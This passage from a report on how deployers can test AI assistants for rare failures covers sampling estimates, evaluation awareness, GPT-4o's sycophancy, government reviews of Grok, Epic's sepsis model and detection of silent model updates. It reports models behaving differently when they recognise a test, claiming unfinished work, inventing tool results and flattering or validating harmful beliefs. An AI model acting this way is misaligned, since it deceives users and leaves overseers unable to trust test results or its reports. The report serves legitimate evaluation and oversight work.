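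The forecasts also depend on which prompts are in the sample, and they underestimated the worst case 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where real users ask different kinds of questions from the testers.

Most of their experiments used the probabilities that a model assigns to particular words, which a customer of a finished product normally cannot see. The alternative is to run each prompt many times. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers in total. A deployer with direct access to the model could in principle do the same, but with that many answers it could look for one-in-10,000 failures directly.

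Angell and colleagues used the model's weights to reduce the number of answers needed. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which otherwise took 10 to 20 times as many. The technique also worked for hallucination and sycophancy in two small models. However, each estimate applies to a single prompt, and few deployers have the weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses even rarer outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which plain sampling is computationally infeasible.

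Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took a more direct approach, keeping the opening of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next answer. Their forecasts of failure rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured, but some were much worse. They predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming it would fail as often as its predecessor.

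The researchers checked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations and calculated that they could detect any that occurred in at least 0.003% of them. By the 3/p rule, about 100,000 conversations would be enough to see such a failure at least once. They needed more because they assumed their audit would reliably recognise a new kind of failure only if it occurred at least ten times.

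A housing agency could copy the idea on a small scale. If its own DPIA allowed it, the agency could keep 5,000 of its officers' old requests and rerun them whenever the supplier changed the model. If someone checked the answers, the agency would have a 95% chance in each run of finding a failure that occurs about once in 1,700 requests.

### When the model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and among the commercial models the newest in each family did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported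 that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones within a few months.

The style of a test makes a large difference to whether a model recognizes it as one. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Some of the misclassified real conversations came from users informally trying out what the model could do, as a cautious officer might at first.

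Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier research in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance above 1%. But the effect may be larger in newer models. In a tentative experiment reported in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark.

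In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, whether accurately or not, changed the results substantially. An agency therefore can't correct for the gap between tests and real use by assuming that its test results are always too good.

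Developers do not always measure the effect either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of how much or in which direction it changed the model's behaviour. For ordinary office failures, an agency has a modest advantage over the developer because it can take its evidence from real work in a pilot.

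### Which failures an ordinary deployer can see

The measurements by Williams and colleagues give a rough idea of how common some model failures are. The last two columns of the table apply the detection formula to the rates measured for GPT-5.4.

| What the model did | Times per 100,000 answers | Chance of appearing in 500 tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise | 322 | 80% | 930 |
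| Claimed to have completed work it had not done | 259 | 73% | 1,150 |
| Misstated or invented the results of a tool | 207 | 64% | 1,450 |
| Used the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 35 | 16% | 8,500 |
| Reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5 | 3% | 58,000 |

The rates come from ChatGPT conversations without attached files and leave out business customers, so an assistant that reads case files could do better or worse. They also depend on a model grader that could read GPT-5.4's private reasoning. The first row does not count honest mistakes, so false statements of all kinds must be more common than 322 in 100,000.

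An ordinary deployer with a few hundred well-chosen files and an officer who knows the answers can expect to see false statements if they occur in more than about 0.6% of summaries. The cardiologists' rate of 6.5% would be obvious within a day. With a thousand or more tests, the deployer would probably also see the assistant claim to have checked a document it never opened, but only if the tester looked at what the assistant had done.

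Sycophancy and obedience to hidden instructions may never appear in a random sample of neutral requests, but a small agency can still test for them. An officer can write 30 leading questions or plant instructions in 30 test documents. If the model fails one time in ten, the officer has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A single agency can't expect to find the failures at the bottom of the table unless it knows what triggers them. At a rate of five in 100,000, a failure would probably occur at least once during the 30-person pilot, but if only one occurrence in ten were recognised, the chance of anyone noticing would be about 12%.

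## Who found known model failures, before and after launch

In theory, a small deployer should see common failures and miss most rare ones. But common failures can also go unnoticed because nobody tested for them, or because managers trusted a good score over a tester's doubts. A few recent cases are documented well enough to show who noticed the failure and how.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. In its own account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In an exchange that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness,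 and ChatGPT offered lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The cause lay in the model's training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

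Before release, OpenAI tested the model on prepared sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who were given early access also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

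OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a few testers had partly observed it before the update launched, but none of the pre-launch tests measured it. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

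An organisation that assessed ChatGPT in March would have examined the model before the update. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so the organisation would have had no reason to reopen its assessment. An officer with 30 leading questions could probably have found the problem in an afternoon. But if the organisation had run a pilot and asked staff how much they liked the assistant, it might well have repeated OpenAI's mistake.

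### What American agencies found when they tested Grok

The antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025 were much easier to notice than failures in a housing agency's assistant would be, because Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. The agency's assistant gives its answers in private, and often only one officer reads them.

xAI blamed a faulty system prompt. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* describes an apparent new instruction telling Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims. If that was the cause, an agency that tested Grok in June would have found nothing. One that reached the model through an API, with its own instructions, might never have encountered the problem.

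Because of the posts, xAI reportedly lost a planned deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. GSA's AI safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from the agency's data scientists. A GSA official said they tried to reproduce the reported output, checked for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. The chief data officer's office concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, and in September GSA (2025) announced that each agency could buy access for 42 cents.

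Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, had told FedScoop that the agency approves "model families" that pass its evaluations. The official named only Grok 3 and Grok 4 as tested, while the deal also covered Grok 4 Fast. Approving a whole family saves work, but it assumes its members behave alike. Two versions of GPT-4o had recently behaved very differently despite sharing a name.

Other government reviews were less favourable to Grok. The table combines FedScoop's reporting with the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies largely on anonymous sources.

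| Reviewer | Finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, under President Biden | Training data hard to trace, weak safeguards, too little testing by xAI for ways to attack the model | The office declined to use Grok |
| National Security Agency, November 2024 | Security concerns that did not apply to other models, including Claude | Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok |
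| GSA, summer 2025 | Grok 4 met the safety team's guidelines | The September purchasing deal |
| GSA, in a report known by February 2026 | Safety failures that were not limited to unusual cases | Grok stayed off USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying out models |
| Pentagon's responsible AI team, in memos known by February 2026 | Safety problems, and doubts about government ethics standards | The Pentagon continued its plans to deploy Grok |

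The later GSA report described "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unguarded" presumably means with few or no filters and protective instructions. The tendency therefore probably comes from the model itself, so other deployers would inherit it. According to Futurism, which cites the Journal's reporting, GSA also considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. GSA's two verdicts could both be right, because a model that is unsafe without safeguards can be acceptable with them.

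Buyers can therefore find model-level failures before they deploy a model. But GSA has its own AI safety team and data scientists and buys for the whole federal government, so it is not a typical deployer. Its findings also did not determine what other agencies did. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI left in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. A spokesman said the department looked forward to deploying Grok very soon. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the defence secretary whether the department had done its usual testing and evaluation of Grok.

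A second public failure came in January 2026, when people used Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent. Warren's letter cites researchers' estimate of more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. xAI responded by limiting the image tools to paying customers, which did not change the model. The model and its release probably both contributed to the failure, because the model made the images on request and the company had made the tools widely available. An agency that wanted to use Grok to summarise files would have had little reason to test its image editing.

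### A hospital tests its sepsis alarm

The University of Michigan's test of a sepsis alarm is the strongest example in deployers' favor. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model meant to warn of sepsis early. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The model is a statistical formula, much simpler than a language model, but a hospital that buys it is in a similar position to the housing agency because another company built the model and keeps its workings private.

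Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan used the records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 to work out which patients had developed sepsis, then compared this with the scores from Epic's model. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's figure as 0.76 to 0.83 and the hospital's as 0.63.

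Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's alert threshold the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, and caught 843. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays altogether, so the share of alerts that were right was:

843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case of sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

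Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a shortage of data was not the problem. Epic and Singh's team disagreed about what counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Singh's team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients.

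University of Michigan researchers later applied an even stricter test, using only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. The model did no better than a coin toss, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A deployer can therefore find a serious fault without seeing inside the model if it has its own records and its own definition of success.

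The first study, however, appeared only in June 2021, three years after Epic released the model, when hundreds of hospitals had already installed it. Any large hospital could have run a similar comparison on old records before its staff relied on the alerts.

### What Epic did next

Epic released a second version in August 2022. It adopted Sepsis-3, the current international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it on patients, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

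These changes closely match the Michigan criticisms, but Epic said it started work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared. The study may have influenced the new version even if it did not prompt it. Epic also said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. That may be true, but the definition came out in 2016, two years before the model's release.

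*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site. The table also includes the range of results from earlier outside tests of the first version, taken from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

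| Who measured it | Version 1 (AUC) | Version 2 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| University of Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 | – |
| Earlier outside tests | 0.47–0.83 | – |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

Even the better model needed local testing. The score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Of the patients flagged at those thresholds, 13% to 26% had sepsis. All four systems had first trained the model on their own patients, as Epic recommends, so the results don't show how well it works without local training.

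Hospitals were slow to switch versions after the fault became known. In August 2025, three years after the second version came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first, while 95 used the second.

A housing agency would find it harder to use Michigan's method to check a language model. The hospital could check the sepsis model's numerical scores for 38,455 stays by computer because each patient's record later showed whether the warning was right. To check a paragraph from an assistant, a housing officer would first have to write the correct version.

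### How many hospitals test the models they use

Many of Epic's other customers lack the staff of Michigan, a large research hospital. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 national survey. About 65% used predictive models, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to Healthcare Dive, these tests were local, and the accuracy tests used the hospital's own data.

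Better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that bought models. Hospitals that buy a model may need local tests most, because someone else designed it around different patients, but they often have the fewest people who could run the tests.

The share of hospitals that test is rising. The US health department's technology office, ONC, compared the 2023 survey with the following year's and counted the hospitals that had checked all or most of their predictive models:

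| Kind of check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% |

These figures probably overstate hospitals' testing a little. Hospitals described their own work, and only about half answered the 2024 survey, although ONC weighted the answers to correct for that. A hospital that ran one quick check could give the same answer as one that repeated the Michigan study. In 2024, 21% of the hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for bias.

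*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covered a slightly wider group of hospitals and found that about a third did none of these three checks on most of their predictive models. Of that third, 28% were already using generative AI, the kind that writes text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of all US hospitals used generative AI by 2025, and 85% of those had tools from third-party developers. A third of hospitals used AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses, which is close to what the housing agency wants from its assistant.

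The testing figures cover only predictive models. Generative tools are harder to check and hospitals adopted them faster, so the share of hospitals that test them thoroughly could easily be lower. Still, 61% is much higher than the privacy record would lead one to expect, and it suggests that organisations will test a model when they have the data and see a direct risk to the people they serve.

### Failures that never become incidents

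A history of incidents will underrate assessments, because an assessment that prevents a failure leaves no incident to count. Suppose buyers consider 100 faulty products and reject 60 of them after an assessment. Users then complain about all 40 that go into use. Anyone who counts only incidents will conclude that users found every fault, although assessments kept 60 of the faulty products out of use.

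When the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok under President Biden, there was no harm to report. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision more than a year later, and only because people talked to reporters about a different dispute. Other agencies may have turned down models for equally good reasons without anyone outside hearing of it.

This bias is weaker for model-level failures than for other failures. If the housing agency finds a fault in its own access rights and fixes it, the fault disappears. If it finds that a model invents debts and rejects the product, a bank that uses the same model can still run into the failure, and the bank's customers may make it public. A model-level failure stays out of the record only if nearly every buyer rejects the model or the developer repairs it in time.

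If deployers often caught such failures early, some accounts of later incidents should mention a buyer's earlier warning. The reporting on Grok mentions one. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o mentions the company's testers and users but no warning from a business customer, though those customers had only a few days to give one.

News coverage also favours some kinds of failure. A chatbot that praises Hitler will make headlines, but an assistant that leaves a disability out of one summary in 50 probably won't, even if it harms more people. At that rate, an ordinary deployer could find the omission with a few hundred tests, so famous incidents may understate what deployers could detect.

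### Assessment as a continuing process

Defenders of impact assessments can reply that the law provides for them to continue after launch. Under Article 35(11) of the GDPR, a controller must review, where necessary and at least when the risk changes, whether it still processes data as its DPIA describes. For the housing agency, a new model that invents twice as many debts would clearly change the risk.

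The agency can comply only if it knows that the risk has changed. It can usually read about a supplier's office move or new subcontractor in a document, but the assistant may look exactly the same after an upstream developer retrains the model. Even an organisation that reviews its DPIA after every system change will miss an unannounced update.

For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act also requires the deployer to monitor the system using the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

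Article 73 then requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

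A single agency may see a rare failure only once, but these rules could help because an authority that receives reports from many deployers can compare them. However, the authority learns of a failure only if somebody notices it and considers it serious. A wrongly stopped benefit might qualify, but a model's tendency to agree with officers probably would not, even if it slightly affected thousands of decisions. Neither article covers a general office assistant.

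Neither article requires anyone to tell the upstream developer. The housing agency would report to its supplier, and the supplier to the authority. The deadlines are also long compared with how quickly developers can update models. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o well within 15 days, so a report that arrived on the last permitted day would have described a model ChatGPT no longer used.

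American guidance is similar. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that federal agencies must reassess AI that presents a serious risk and cannot assume an earlier approval is still enough. It calls Grok a real-world test of that commitment after the sexual images of January 2026.

Monitoring also matters when the model stays the same. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the first Epic sepsis model issued many more alerts when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. The mix of patients had changed, so a hospital's earlier measurements no longer showed how many alerts its nurses would get. A housing agency could see a similar change if a new law brought it a different kind of claim.

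### Why an updated model needs new tests

Retraining a model changes its weights and therefore the probability of every answer. Clean test results from the old version are still a rough guide to the new one, since most updates probably change most behaviour only a little, but they don't set an upper limit on the new version's failure rate.

Things other than the weights can also change behind an API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, new system prompts, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run). A host can quantise a model without telling customers or changing the model's name.

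Snap wrote five versions of its DPIA for My AI in nine months, so repeated assessment is possible. But an agency that rewrote its whole DPIA after every model update would soon run short of staff, and it would still need to know when updates happened. It can use a small automatic check to decide when a full rewrite is worthwhile.

### Detecting a silent change

The basic method is for the agency to send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare all the answers from one date with all those from another, because a single different answer means little.

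In *You've Changed* (2025), researchers did this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way of checking whether two samples come from the same source. It can use any measurable feature of the text, such as length. For each date, the agency calculates what share of the answers is shorter than 50 words, 51 words, 52 words and so on, which gives two rising curves. The test statistic D is the largest vertical gap between them. With n answers on each date, the agency can suspect a change at the usual 5% significance level if:

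D > 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n)

With 200 answers from each date, the threshold is 0.136. If 40% of answers were shorter than 100 words in March and 60% were in April, the gap is at least 0.20, so something has probably changed. The researchers could also detect subtle prompt injection this way, and they suggested that developers share the work through community-run observatories. A group of housing agencies could do the same and split the cost.

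A more sensitive method tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which some APIs reveal. These can shift slightly even when the visible answer stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and collected over 1.7 million responses. An endpoint is the address to which customers send their requests. Each check was very cheap because it requested just one token, which is a word or part of a word.

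They found 37 suspected changes in that time, at 29 (about 15%) of the endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved models with public weights. The company that hosts such a model can alter how it runs, though a customer might expect it to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy.

The researchers asked some providers about the earlier changes. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The suspected changes remain unconfirmed, but the researchers set a very strict threshold for counting one. Their measure had to rise at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and also pass a fixed minimum.

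Frequent checking requires a strict threshold. Hourly checks of 189 endpoints over 120 days come to about 544,000 comparisons. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise roughly 27,000 alarms even if no provider had changed anything. An agency that checks one assistant each week would get two or three false alarms a year at the same rate, and it could repeat the check the next day before calling anyone.

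*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method for ordinary customers, who can only send prompts and read answers. The method first records how a model behaves, then later checks whether the model is still the same. The researchers tried to keep the later check cheap because customers have to run it repeatedly. They evaluated the method on live APIs and on realistic changes of different sizes, including fine-tuning and the removal of some weights.

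All three methods detect a difference without showing whether the new version is better or worse. A change in the system prompt can also cause a detectable difference, so the agency would still not know whether the model was the cause.

To learn whether the assistant has become worse, the agency should include prompts that test for the failures it cares about. Suppose an officer writes 30 leading questions about files in which the claimant did nothing wrong. The assistant agrees with three of the false suggestions in March and 12 in April. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur about 1.5% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 20%, the agency would need about 200 questions on each date.

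The check would also have to run often, because the sycophantic GPT-4o was fully live for only about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it. A weekly check would have had slightly less than an even chance of running in that time. A daily check of 30 questions would almost certainly have run, and would have taken little effort if another program marked the answers as "agrees" or "disagrees". These answers are much easier to mark than a whole summary, because the officer already knows that every suggestion is false.

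When a check reveals a change, the agency can ask its supplier what happened, but it may get the same answer that Lambda and Nebius gave. The agency should then rerun its original tests on the new version and have officers check every summary against the file until the results are in.
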